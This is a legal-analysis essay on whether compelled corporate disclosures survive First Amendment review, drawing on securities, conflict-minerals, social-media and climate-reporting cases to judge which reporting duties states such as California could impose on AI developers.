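*Stock Market Magazine* had a circulation of 15,000 and was essentially the work of two people. It profiled companies in glowing terms and never criticized them or their stock. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the companies or their publicists wrote many of the articles, and the companies also bought reprints and advertising. Under the Securities Act of 1933, anyone who publishes a description of a security in return for payment from its issuer must disclose the payment. The SEC asked a court to order the magazine to disclose what it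 received.

In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Wall Street Publishing Institute, Inc* (1988), the SEC argued that the magazine articles at issue were commercial speech. Judge Laurence Silberman of the D.C. Circuit doubted this because they looked like ordinary stories, but he concluded that the government could regulate them anyway. Speech about buying and selling securities, he wrote, "forms a distinct category of communications", over which the government has at least as much power as it has over commercial speech. In his view, judges did not need to weigh each of the government's objectives within an overall scheme of regulation like this one. He also made a strong practical argument that nobody could regulate the market if the First Amendment fully protected speech used to sell securities.

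But Silberman rejected the SEC's demand that the magazine also disclose when it had printed articles supplied free by companies. To enforce that, officials and judges would have had to decide how much of a company's text an editor had kept, and Silberman thought this would interfere with editorial control. He would allow an order to disclose direct payments, or purchases of advertising and reprints, if the SEC could prove that they were made in exchange for articles. Even in this special field, the First Amendment limited what the government could demand. In its 2014 ruling on conflict minerals, the same court refused to relax its review "just because Congress used the 'securities' label", according to Cal Corporate Law's *Name and Shame No More* (2014).

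Norton offers a historical defense of securities disclosure. The Supreme Court now decides which categories of speech are unprotected by looking for a long tradition of regulating them. Norton would ask what problem the tradition addressed. Since the 1930s, Congress has required disclosure because companies know far more than investors about what they are selling. Under this approach, a new rule that addresses the same problem belongs to the tradition even if it concerns a new danger, such as cybersecurity. Cleveland (2025), in *Shareholder Activism & Unconstitutionally Compelled Speech*, disagrees, at least about shareholder activism. He argues that the Court's recent decisions make some of the speech the SEC compels in that area unconstitutional, and that most scholars have sided with the SEC without giving the subject much attention.

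Norton's defense is persuasive for ordinary financial reporting, but it would not help California much with SB 53, which protects the public rather than investors and has no comparable history. Silberman's reasoning doesn't help much either, because it depended on extensive federal regulation of the whole industry. Securities law still requires developers that sell shares to the public to tell investors about their main risks, whatever happens to the state AI laws.

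### Essential government operations

Another explanation began with *Barnette*. Justice Frank Murphy, who voted for the pupils, wrote separately that people may have to speak when "essential operations of government" require it, for example to give evidence in court.

More than fifty years later, the Eighth Circuit relied on this idea in *United States v. Sindel* (1995). The Internal Revenue Service wanted Richard Sindel, a lawyer, to disclose information about two clients on a form for reporting cash payments above $10,000. He argued, among other things, that this compelled him to speak. The court rejected that claim because he was giving information to the tax authorities, not spreading a political or ideological message to the public. In *United States v. Arnold* (2014), the Fifth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a law requiring sex offenders to register their addresses.

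The D.C. Circuit then used the idea to defend a securities rule. Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund with more than $100 million in shares, had to send the SEC a quarterly list of its holdings, which the SEC normally publishes. The fund bought stakes in companies to press their managers for changes, and it feared that publicity would drive up share prices before it had bought enough. It asked to keep its holdings secret but refused to give the SEC the details needed to judge the request.

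In the D.C. Circuit's *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), Judge Janice Rogers Brown compared the SEC's demand for details of a fund's holdings to a tax return. The SEC was the fund's "only audience" at that stage and was not trying to manipulate public debate, so its demand needed only to be a rational way of deciding whether to keep the holdings secret. Brown did not decide whether the SEC could publish the holdings, because the fund might still get an exemption. The ruling therefore supports confidential filings much more than public ones.

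This exemption covers the most familiar examples, but nobody has defined "essential". It also fits awkwardly with *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that compelled statements of fact burden speech just as compelled opinions do. That weakens *Sindel*'s reliance on the absence of an ideological message. But as Volokh points out, the Court also suggested that a state could collect financial forms from professional fundraisers and publish them itself. The Court seems to have assumed that a duty to report facts to the government was constitutional.

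Lower courts disagree on how far that assumption goes. Courts in Minnesota and Texas upheld duties to report suspected child abuse, comparing them to tax rules. In 2018 the federal appeals court in New York held that prison guards could not force an inmate to inform on others. Volokh thinks the court's reasoning suggests that laws requiring people to report crimes are also unconstitutional.

*Book People v. Wong* (2024) is the most useful recent case for AI because Texas tried to extend the exemption for factual reporting to evaluations. Its law required booksellers to rate the sexual content of books before selling them to public schools. The state education agency would post the ratings online and could require sellers to replace their ratings with its own. According to the Fifth Circuit (2024), one Houston bookstore with annual sales of just over $1 million estimated that rating the books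 it had already sold would cost between $4 million and $500 million.

Texas argued that the ratings served government operations. The judges disagreed because a seller would have to consider each book in context, "weighing and balancing" several factors. LexBlog's *In Bed with Book Vendors* (2024) explains that the judges thought this went well beyond disclosing demographic or similar facts. They also found the ratings too controversial and too dependent on judgment to qualify for the more lenient treatment of commercial disclosures. When the full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, a dissenting judge objected that the law compelled nobody to speak, since it applied only to sellers who wanted to do business with schools.

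Summarizing a model's catastrophic risk also involves weighing several factors, so a state that called such summaries an essential government operation would probably face the same objection. The state AI laws are less intrusive than the Texas law in one respect, because officials can't replace a developer's conclusion about risk with their own and publish it under the company's name.

### Fear of unsettling thousands of rules

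Some judges have worried more about what would happen without the exemption than about the reason for it. A 2003 Maine law required pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription coverage for health plans, to tell their clients about conflicts of interest and payments from drug manufacturers. The managers' trade association challenged the law partly as compelled speech, and lost in *Pharmaceutical Care Management Association v. Rowe* (2005). Chief Judge Michael Boudin wrote that there were thousands of similar rules, including those on product labels, chemical spills, accidents and tax returns, and that it was a mistake to suppose each needed an extensive First Amendment analysis.

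Justice Breyer made a similar argument in *Reed*. He listed securities rules, energy labels and income tax statements among the regulations that depend on content. He warned that applying strict scrutiny to all of them would be "a recipe for judicial management of ordinary government regulatory activity". Norton notes that the *Reed* majority did not try to explain how its rule would treat such examples.

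Boudin and Breyer had a good reason to doubt a doctrine that puts the duty to file tax returns at risk, but they did not say how to recognize a routine rule. A judge can learn little about a new disclosure duty from the number of old ones. A court could strike down a duty to forecast an AI catastrophe without endangering spill-reporting requirements, as long as it explained how the two differ.

The California Supreme Court came closer to a usable distinction in 2013, when it upheld a state law requiring prescription-claims processors to compile statistics and send them to their customers. The duty was free-standing in Volokh's sense, like a developer's safety report, because the processors could meet it separately from anything else they wanted to say. The court also pointed out that the processors had to state facts. This matters just as much, because a test based only on whether a statement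 stands alone would also permit compelled opinions.

### The absence of lawsuits

The simplest explanation is that few people sued. Chen suggests that disclosure duties are so common that most people rarely think about them, let alone see them as violations of their rights. Professionals display their licenses, employers post notices about labor rights, and restaurants put their inspection grades in the window.

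For much of the period when routine reporting developed, a company that objected to a form also had no promising federal speech claim. As late as 1922, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee did not bind the states. The Court began protecting commercial speech only about four decades after Congress passed the main securities laws.

The best explanation for why there are so few old cases is probably that businesses rarely claimed a right against compelled speech. This explanation helps a state least in court, because a company doesn't lose a right when its predecessors fail to claim it. Some businesses did object, and a few won, including the railway that defeated Georgia's "service letter" law in 1894.

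Volokh explains that legislators wanted employers to give dismissed workers these letters because an employer could hint at misconduct by refusing a reference, without risking the libel suit that a written accusation could bring. A duty to state the reason for dismissal, combined with liability for lying, would give the worker a true account. Courts in Kansas and Texas followed Georgia's in striking down such laws in 1909 and 1914, but Missouri's highest court upheld one in 1916. Some courts thus rejected even a duty to give one person a factual letter that did not alter anything else the employer wanted to say, so ordinary business disclosures were never completely immune from speech challenges.

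Companies now have legal grounds and a motive to sue. Shiffrin writes in *Qualified Absolutism, Categorical Balancing, and New Categories* that most securities law is outside the First Amendment's scope, but "litigators press against those boundaries". Scholars had argued for stricter review of securities rules since at least 1988. In 2021, West Virginia's attorney general promised to defeat the SEC in court if the agency required companies to report on climate risk.

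A 2023 case suggests that ordinary disclosure rules can survive First Amendment challenges. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued over an SEC rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. The Fifth Circuit applied Zauderer review and held that the explanations were factual and uncontroversial information. The court still threw out the rule that December because the SEC had not properly answered public comments or assessed the rule's costs and benefits.

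On the speech question, the ruling favored disclosure, even though the court often rules against federal agencies. It would help a state defend the duty to justify changes to an AI safety framework, since a company's reasons for its own decision are a fact about the company. But the judges still applied the First Amendment to the rule, so the SEC had to pass a test that earlier securities rules had rarely faced.

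### Reporting to an agency instead of the public

A state worried about a First Amendment challenge could collect reports in confidence, as California, New York and Illinois do with incident reports and assessments of internal use. *Full Value* and *Sindel* both support this approach. A company that reports only to an official doesn't have to convey a message to the public, and the report can't damage its reputation with customers unless it leaks.

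The main authority on the other side is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors, which they already reported to the IRS. The state promised to keep the names confidential, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 donor forms online. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for all charities by a vote of six to three. The majority held that a demand for donor names must be narrowly tailored to the state's interest, even when only officials will see them. California was collecting names from tens of thousands of charities every year but had rarely used them to start an investigation, and it could have asked for them when it suspected fraud. Chief Justice John Roberts added that federal tax collection might raise different issues.

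The Court extended its concern about donors in the *First Choice* ruling of April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed an anti-abortion pregnancy center for donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. According to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026), the state wanted to contact a sample of donors to find out whether the center had misled them into thinking it provided abortions.

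Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the center could sue before any court enforced the subpoena because the demand itself injured the center, as it would deter people from supporting it. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Saved the First Amendment From a Preclusion Trap* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey, which disagrees with the center about policy, shared its concern that such subpoenas put all advocacy groups at risk. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was valid.

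Both cases protect freedom of association, which differs from a company's wish not to state facts. Chen separates the two because a demand for members' or donors' names can frighten people out of joining a cause. A report that a model escaped its developer's control doesn't identify anyone's political supporters. An AI company would have a stronger claim under these cases if a state demanded the names of people who funded its lobbying.

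*Washington Post v. McManus* (2019) raises a different problem with confidential reporting. Maryland required websites, including newspapers' sites, to publish who had bought political advertisements and to keep records for state officials to inspect. The Fourth Circuit barred the state from enforcing either requirement against the newspapers that sued. Goldman's *Talk Notes on the Constitutionality of Transparency Requirements for Internet Services* quotes the judges' warning that the inspection requirement "brings the state into an unhealthy entanglement with news outlets".

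Goldman, a critic of mandatory transparency, thinks the same concern applies to internet services that make editorial decisions, because officials can't check a company's disclosures without investigating those decisions. For a publisher, a private inspection may therefore be more intrusive than a short public notice. He doesn't extend the argument to ordinary products, and he accepts requirements such as nutrition labels. An AI developer could more plausibly use the argument against an inquiry into how its chatbot answers political questions than against a requirement to report the theft of its model weights.

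Confidentiality also does little to change what a company has to write, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) when it blocked a California duty to prepare confidential reports on how online products might harm children. A state can therefore reduce its legal risk by collecting facts in private, but confidentiality helps much less when the company must give an opinion about danger.

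## The case for strict review of compelled judgments about risk

Someone can think that judges should not interfere with laws that require tax returns and ingredient lists, and still object when a state orders a company to call its own product dangerous. The objection is to what the company must say, so it doesn't depend on opposing regulation in general.

Suppose a state made AI developers publish the chance that their models will cause a catastrophe. No instrument measures that chance, so a developer would have to offer an opinion. The state would have chosen the question and defined "catastrophe", so the developer would be joining a public argument on terms it might reject. Customers and politicians would treat a high figure as a reason to avoid or restrict a legal product. The state could instead publish its own estimate. If all this is right, the law resembles the compelled flag salute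 in *Barnette* more than a factual product label, and the state should have to show that no less restrictive law would achieve its aim.

Federal appeals judges have developed each part of this argument in cases about minerals, weedkiller, social media and children's websites. They applied strict scrutiny only in the two cases about online speech. In the others, the government lost under intermediate scrutiny. The cases therefore support denying *Zauderer* review to compelled judgments more strongly than they support always applying strict scrutiny. However, the Ninth Circuit has since applied strict scrutiny to supply-chain emissions reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026).

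### Whether a judgment about danger is an opinion

California required a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate after an international agency called it "probably carcinogenic" (Inside Class Actions, *Citing First Amendment Issues Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement*, 2023). The Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a permanent injunction against the warning, partly because the risk was "never confirmed by any regulatory body" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff, *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*). Courts have also blocked warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some fried and baked foods. Sokhansanj and Arnold attribute the rulings on both chemicals to scientific debate about the danger.

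Official views of a risk can also change. Judge Raymond Randolph gave an example in the D.C. Circuit's *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015). In 1977 another appeals court upheld a federal order against advertisements claiming that eggs don't raise cholesterol. By 2015 a government advisory committee had found "no appreciable relationship" between the cholesterol people eat and the cholesterol in their blood. Randolph added that a writer can turn many opinions into apparent facts by deleting the words "in my opinion".

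A statement is not an opinion merely because it involves judgment or concerns the future. Businesses report estimates every day. Accountants estimate how many customers will never pay their bills, and engineers estimate how much weight a bridge can carry. Few people would call either figure a political opinion. But accountants and engineers work with shared methods. Two accountants with the same ledgers should reach similar figures, and a third can show that one of them made a mistake. Nobody has a comparable method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so two honest developers with the same test results could publish very different numbers.

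A state might answer that a developer's estimate is at least a fact about the developer. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument about share buybacks in 2023, but the Ninth Circuit was much less receptive a year later, in a case about a California law requiring social media companies to report their policies on hate speech.

### Speaking in the state's vocabulary

Under the 2010 law on conflict minerals, companies had to investigate whether gold, tin, tantalum or tungsten in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) or its neighbors. If a company used minerals from those countries and couldn't show that they had not benefited armed groups there, it had to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and state on its website, that its product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The manufacturers' association accepted the duties to investigate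 and to list the products, and objected only to the label.

Two of the three judges agreed. Randolph wrote that products and minerals don't fight wars, and that "conflict free" is a metaphor for moral responsibility. A company might condemn the violence and deny any blame for it, but would still have to "confess blood on its hands". The government had argued that Congress had defined the phrase precisely. Randolph thought this made no difference, because if a definition were enough, a legislature could define "fair trade" or "environmentally sustainable" as it liked and make companies announce that their products were neither.

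The judges took two routes to this result. In 2014 they relied on the narrow reading of *Zauderer*, but the full D.C. Circuit rejected that reading a few months later, in a case about country-of-origin labels on meat. On rehearing in 2015, the panel held instead that the lenient test covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale. The conflict label failed intermediate scrutiny, so the judges didn't decide whether strict scrutiny applied. As a separate ground, they held that the label was not purely factual and uncontroversial.

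Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, noting that a company could add any explanation it wanted, including that federal law required it to use the phrase. The manufacturers would presumably have accepted a duty to quote the legal definition, and he couldn't see why a shorthand for that definition should be unconstitutional. He also found it odd that a statement on every package would receive more lenient review than the same statement made once a year on a website.

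Randolph answered that companies can explain almost any compelled statement, so the chance to explain can't by itself justify the compulsion. His argument was stronger because, if the definition would have informed investors just as well, the government had little reason to insist on a slogan that also assigned blame. But Srinivasan's point about websites is hard to answer, and it matters for AI because developers publish their safety reports online, not on packages.

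Chen, who would let states compel most true statements of fact, concedes that "conflict minerals" may imply a moral judgment that a fuller description of the minerals' origin would not. His second example is the meat labels, which originally had to say where an animal was "slaughtered". Regulators later allowed "harvested" instead. Chen thinks such words are a problem because they are not purely factual, whether or not anyone finds them controversial.

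Chen reports two objections from the law professor Rebecca Tushnet. The first is that judges might argue about whether a word is value-laden, just as they now argue about whether a fact is controversial. The second is that courts may be wrong to distrust emotional language, since emotion is part of how people reason. Chen accepts that hard cases would remain, but he expects fewer of them because a plain fact about a divisive subject would pass his test. He also agrees that emotion has a place in deliberation, but replies that the government can make emotional appeals in its own name. Under his approach, a state could require an AI developer to publish a worrying test result but could not require it to call the result worrying.

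California's social media law, at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), gave companies more freedom. Twice a year, large platforms had to tell the attorney general whether and how their terms of service defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and misinformation. They also had to describe their policies on each category and report how many posts they had flagged and acted on. A company that left out or misrepresented required information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

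The state did not prescribe any answers, and a platform with no definition of misinformation could say so. The judges thought this made little difference, because even that answer would reveal the company's view on whether to define and restrict such content. They said the law required a platform to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State", and in doing so take a position on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". They asked, for example, whether the state could make a company reveal whether it considers a post quoting campus protesters to be hate speech. They classified the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive that standard.

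This seriously weakens the reply that a company can protect itself by writing its own answer. Still, the judges distinguished a platform's existing terms and policies, which "may be commercial speech", from its opinions about them. Sokhansanj and Arnold read this as suggesting that a state could require companies to disclose the policies. That inference is reasonable, but states shouldn't rely on it too heavily, because the judges expressly left undecided whether California could require platforms to submit their current terms and describe how they enforce them. X's appeal did not challenge a separate duty to post its terms publicly.

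The political subject probably mattered as much as the demand for an opinion. That would explain why the Fifth Circuit could approve compelled explanations of share buybacks. AI risk is somewhere in between. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help terrorists make a virus, but people disagree about whether current models can, and about what the law should do if they can.

### Pressure on speech and on products

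Naming a harm can lead a company to change what it sells or publishes, even if the law doesn't order it to. The California law at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) came close to ordering such changes. It required businesses to write a report before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. They had to consider eight factors related to harm, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. They then needed a timed plan to reduce or eliminate, before children used the service, any risk they identified.

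The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a key part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. It held that the law compelled businesses to "opine on potential harm to children" and that it "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". To judge whether children might see harmful material, a business must first decide which material is harmful, and much of that material is lawful speech by other people. The court explained that these opinions were "disconnected from any economic transaction", so the lower test for commercial speech did not apply (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*).

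In *X Corp.*, California had not required social media companies to plan any removals, but the judges recognized that the reports would still create pressure. Anything a platform said about hate speech would anger some users, and a platform that declined to define the term would face criticism for doing too little. The judges took this pressure into account but refused to consider whether officials had intended it. Goldman, by contrast, thinks the most likely goal of mandatory transparency for internet services is to control content indirectly and produce material for future lawsuits.

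Congress wanted the conflict label to pressure manufacturers. Randolph agreed with the manufacturers that making a company publicly condemn itself is more effective than government criticism, and that this makes the compulsion worse. Srinivasan replied that having to disclose a high calorie count also invites unwelcome scrutiny, and nobody thinks the requirement is unconstitutional for that reason.

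Srinivasan is right about products. A state that could tax or ban a pesticide does not violate anyone's freedom of speech merely by making the pesticide less popular. Lost sales may be a good reason to demand accurate warnings, but they aren't themselves a First Amendment injury. Pressure to remove lawful speech is different, because the state usually couldn't order the removal directly.

This distinction is harder to apply to AI models because chatbots mostly produce text. A duty to assess whether a model gives useful instructions for a weapon would encourage its developer to make the model refuse requests for them. The developer could compare this to *NetChoice*, but a duty limited to weapons and cyberattacks would put much less lawful speech at risk than one covering anything "potentially harmful" to a child.

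Adler (2016) argues in *Persistent Threats to Commercial Speech* that even plain facts can carry this kind of pressure. The number of true statements about any product is nearly endless, so a government that selects one is judging what should matter to buyers. A warning about traces of mercury in fish, for instance, may distract people from the health benefits of eating fish. Companies may also lobby for such rules to hurt their competitors.

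Adler would therefore apply intermediate scrutiny to all compelled commercial speech, and he expects most existing federal disclosure rules to pass easily. The free-speech group FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* is more broadly suspicious of compelled speech, whether it is "an opinion, or fact, or even just metadata", with a narrow exception for uncontroversial facts that prevent consumers from being deceived. Adler's argument is a good reason to ask legislators why they want a particular fact, but a weaker reason to treat facts and judgments identically, because a company can report its electricity use without endorsing the view that electricity use matters.

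### Whether the state could speak for itself

The government lost the minerals case partly because it seemed to have an alternative. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have published its own list of products it believed were linked to the war. Officials said this would be less effective, but offered no evidence. In the glyphosate case, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the judges likewise found that California "had less burdensome ways to convey its message". In *NetChoice*, according to Law Commentary, the alternatives included encouraging businesses to offer content filters, teaching families to use them and enforcing criminal laws.

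In *X Corp.*, the judges suggested that a platform could say whether it moderates a category of speech without defining the category, or could release a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. In a footnote, they took no position on whether laws requiring these disclosures would be constitutional. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, asks how something can be an alternative if it might be unconstitutional too. Goldman is a critic of the law, but the complaint is fair, because a legislature can't do much with suggestions that the judges won't say are constitutional.

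A government can publish a disclosure itself only if it has the information. California could read the same published research on glyphosate as the companies that sold it, but the federal government knew much less about conflict minerals. Congress had told the Commerce Department to list the facilities around the world that process them. In 2014 the department published a list of all known processors of the four metals, but admitted that it could not tell which ones financed the fighting. Randolph mentioned this as a reason to doubt that the law was working. It also weakens his proposed alternative, that the Commission compile its own list, because the Commission could have done so only from information that companies had gathered and handed over.

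Adler accepts that mandatory disclosure can help when sellers know more than buyers, and he cites research on why companies may want to keep what they know confidential. AI developers have an especially large knowledge advantage before they release a model. The state could publish its own opinion of the model's danger, but it would first need the developer's evidence.

The argument about government speech therefore supports having companies disclose test results and officials publish conclusions in the state's name. This would still involve compelled disclosure, and it would require officials who understand the tests. The state would also miss any well-founded worries that engineers have after months of working with a model but that don't appear in the test results.

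### Five duties for an AI developer

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect those facts to the company's product, and avoid imposing the government's framing of contested issues. They suspect judges are already more cautious about disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than about those that explain how it works. For example, a state might consider five duties for AI developers, starting with the plainest.

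A state could require a developer to disclose how much computing power it used to train a model. The developer can calculate this from its own records, and another engineer could check the result. Even if the requirement implies that bigger models deserve more suspicion, as Adler might say, the developer doesn't have to agree, and the figure describes its own product. A court that considers the disclosure commercial speech should apply Zauderer review, unless it limits that test to advertising and labels or to preventing deception.

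A test score also records something that happened. A developer can report that its model answered 80 of 100 virology questions correctly without saying whether the model is dangerous. Some readers will conclude too much from the score, since answering questions is different from guiding an amateur through laboratory work. Letting the developer explain the score's limits is a good answer to that problem because the compelled statement is true. The state should still name tests carefully, because calling the same exam a "bioweapon danger index" would give the developer a complaint much like the manufacturers' complaint about "conflict free".

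The state could instead require developers to disclose whether a model had crossed their own threshold for dangerous capabilities. This avoids much of the problem in *X Corp.*, because the developer chose the vocabulary. Checking a threshold such as a score of 80% takes only arithmetic, but a threshold such as "meaningful help to a novice" requires a judgment about what counts as meaningful. The Ninth Circuit also objected to making platforms reveal how they had applied their policies, as well as what the policies meant. On balance, this duty looks defensible under intermediate scrutiny, since customers have an obvious interest in whether a company has reached its own threshold. But it gives developers a reason to set vague or very high thresholds.

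A law requiring developers to estimate the chance of catastrophe would be much harder to defend. The developer would have to make assumptions about its model, its users and the rest of the world, with no accepted method for choosing them. It could publish a tiny number, but *X Corp.* suggests that being free to choose the answer doesn't cure the constitutional problem with being forced to give one. The glyphosate ruling would make the law harder to defend under intermediate scrutiny too, because the state would be compelling a statement about a danger that no regulator had confirmed. A state would do better to ask for the evidence behind any estimate the developer had already made. SB 53's required summaries of risk assessments are less vulnerable to challenge than a compelled probability, because the developer chooses the method and doesn't have to produce a number.

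A duty to label a model "dangerous" would be the hardest to defend, because the state would supply both the word and the conclusion. The state might define a dangerous model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that the label was accurate by definition. Srinivasan's dissent offers some support for that approach, but readers would assume that the developer meant "dangerous" in its ordinary sense. The state could convey everything in the definition by requiring the developer to disclose only the number of operations. Cigarette warnings are the best precedent for requiring such a label, but they rest on settled evidence that smoking kills. A state with equally strong evidence against a particular AI model would have a better case for a warning, and could probably also justify keeping the model off the market.

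## A line between emissions data and climate-risk reports

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate laws. One makes large companies report how much greenhouse gas they emit, and the other would make them report how climate change might hurt their business. The ruling, issued on November 9, 2026, is the closest any federal appeals court has come to deciding whether a state can make companies across the economy forecast a danger.

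### The two laws

Governor Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023. SB 253, the emissions law, covers companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. SB 261, the climate-risk law, has a threshold of $500 million. *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, cites an estimate that SB 253 applies to 1,971 companies and SB 261 to 2,675. About a quarter of them are privately held.

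SB 253 requires yearly public reports on three kinds of emissions:

- **Scope 1** emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks.
- **Scope 2** emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling it buys.
- **Scope 3** emissions come from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers, employees' commutes and customers' use of its products.

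Companies must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, and get an outside party to check their figures. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, and Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

SB 261 requires the company to post a report on its website every two years describing the material financial risks it faces from climate change and what it is doing about them. The risks include physical risks, such as floods, and "transition" risks, such as a new carbon tax. The report must follow the recommendations of an international task force on financial disclosure, which cover who oversees the risks, how they might affect the company's strategy, how the company manages them, and which metrics and targets it uses.

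### The trial judge's approach

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that both laws compelled speech on a political subject. The Chamber's *Opening Brief* on appeal accused legislators of openly trying to "shame and pressure" corporations. U-Haul, the only member company to give evidence for the injunction, estimated that complying with both laws would cost at least $3 million a year. Its website already listed "comprehensive climate-change strategies" among its goals.

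California replied that the First Amendment didn't apply because the reports resembled securities filings. Judge Otis Wright disagreed, because the laws covered companies with no outside investors and the state also wanted to reduce emissions, which is not a usual aim of securities rules. But on August 13, 2025, he refused to block either law.

Wright classified both kinds of report as commercial speech, although neither proposes a sale, because many companies already volunteer this information to attract customers and investors. More than 400 companies in the S&P 500 had set targets for cutting emissions. He found emissions figures factual, since there are recognized ways to calculate them, and uncontroversial, since a company doesn't have to accept blame for them, so he applied Zauderer review to SB 253. He thought a climate-risk report was not factual, since assessing the future takes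 judgment, and applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261.

The state's best evidence concerned investors. CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, said that emissions data was crucial to its investment decisions. The evidence about consumers was weaker because it concerned carbon labels on individual products, and SB 253 requires only company-wide totals. Wright suggested that SB 253 might be invalid for a company with no California investors, but that didn't help the Chamber, which had brought a facial challenge.

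The business groups appealed. Because SB 261's first reports were due on January 1, 2026, the groups asked the U.S. Supreme Court for an emergency order on November 10, 2025. Iowa and 24 other states supported them, accusing California of trying to be a "national regulator", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. On November 18, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 proceed. Its two-sentence *Order* (2025) gave no reasons. The groups then withdrew their Supreme Court request.

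### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen explained the majority's reasons in an opinion a year later. The majority held that Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. "[E]missions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", Nguyen wrote in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, because high emissions may indicate a greater risk of poor returns. She added that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. Scope 2 emissions come from someone else's power plant, but a company can calculate them from the energy it bought.

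The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient Zauderer review could apply. It accepted that California had a substantial interest in informing investors and in reducing emissions. The studies showing cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting supported the interest in reducing emissions.

The judges rejected a third interest, which was to prevent misleading claims. Morrison Foerster explains that California had pointed to companies that used environmental branding while lobbying against climate legislation. The judges didn't think this was inherently misleading, and they found no evidence that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

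The Chamber won one of its arguments about evidence, but the majority did not accept two others as applied to a company's own emissions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the Chamber had argued that investors' "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech and that nothing showed the laws would meaningfully cut emissions.

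### Emissions elsewhere in the value chain

The majority held that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech, because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" too far removed from the company's own operations and its dealings with investors. It therefore applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect data from its suppliers and other businesses or use substitutes such as industry averages. The judges thought neither method would be accurate enough to justify requiring the reports when California could encourage voluntary reporting or publish its own estimates. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

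The point about accuracy is persuasive, since an investor learns little about a particular company from an industry average. Inaccuracy is a reason to find that a law fails its test, but it does not make the figures noncommercial. Most of the emissions connected with an oil company come from customers burning its fuel, and those hardly seem remote from its business.

The evidence that investors want Scope 3 figures was also fairly good. CalPERS had said they are material for all companies. From 2018 to 2023, nearly 16,000 companies gave environmental data to CDP, an investor-driven disclosure project, and 49% of them included Scope 3 emissions. Without those figures, a manufacturer can report lower emissions by buying parts it used to make.

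### Climate-risk reports

All three judges agreed that SB 261 is probably unconstitutional. The majority held that it compels "subjective ideological assessments", which are not commercial speech. A company would have to predict new laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. In the majority's view, it would also have to judge how climate change should influence its business model and plans, using a framework the state had chosen. California had argued that a company that doesn't evaluate climate risk could simply say so, but a similar argument had already failed in *X Corp.*

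SB 261 then failed strict scrutiny. The judges thought California could inform investors by giving companies incentives to report voluntarily. The state hadn't shown that risk reports would reduce emissions, and it could regulate emissions directly instead.

### Whether a financial forecast is ideological

Public companies already warn investors about the main risks to their business, including possible changes in the law. California argued that climate-risk reports were "not meaningfully distinct" from those warnings. According to Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*, counsel pointed out at the January 2026 oral argument that a company can report that the war in Ukraine threatens its supplies without commenting on the war. A company can likewise report that climate change poses no material risk to its business, whatever it thinks of climate policy.

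Many companies already used the reporting framework that SB 261 adopted. Wright cited a 2022 survey by an accountants' institute in which more than 71% of companies used it for their climate reporting.

Gibson Dunn, the law firm representing the Chamber, describes the same reports as "speculative risk analyses, and policy views on climate change". It objects that SB 261 applied even to companies that had never spoken publicly about the climate. The popularity of voluntary reporting is a weak answer to that objection, because one company's choice to publish a forecast doesn't waive another's right to stay silent. According to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges spent much of the argument on where to draw the line between standardized, factual data and the "judgment-driven narrative" that SB 261 can require.

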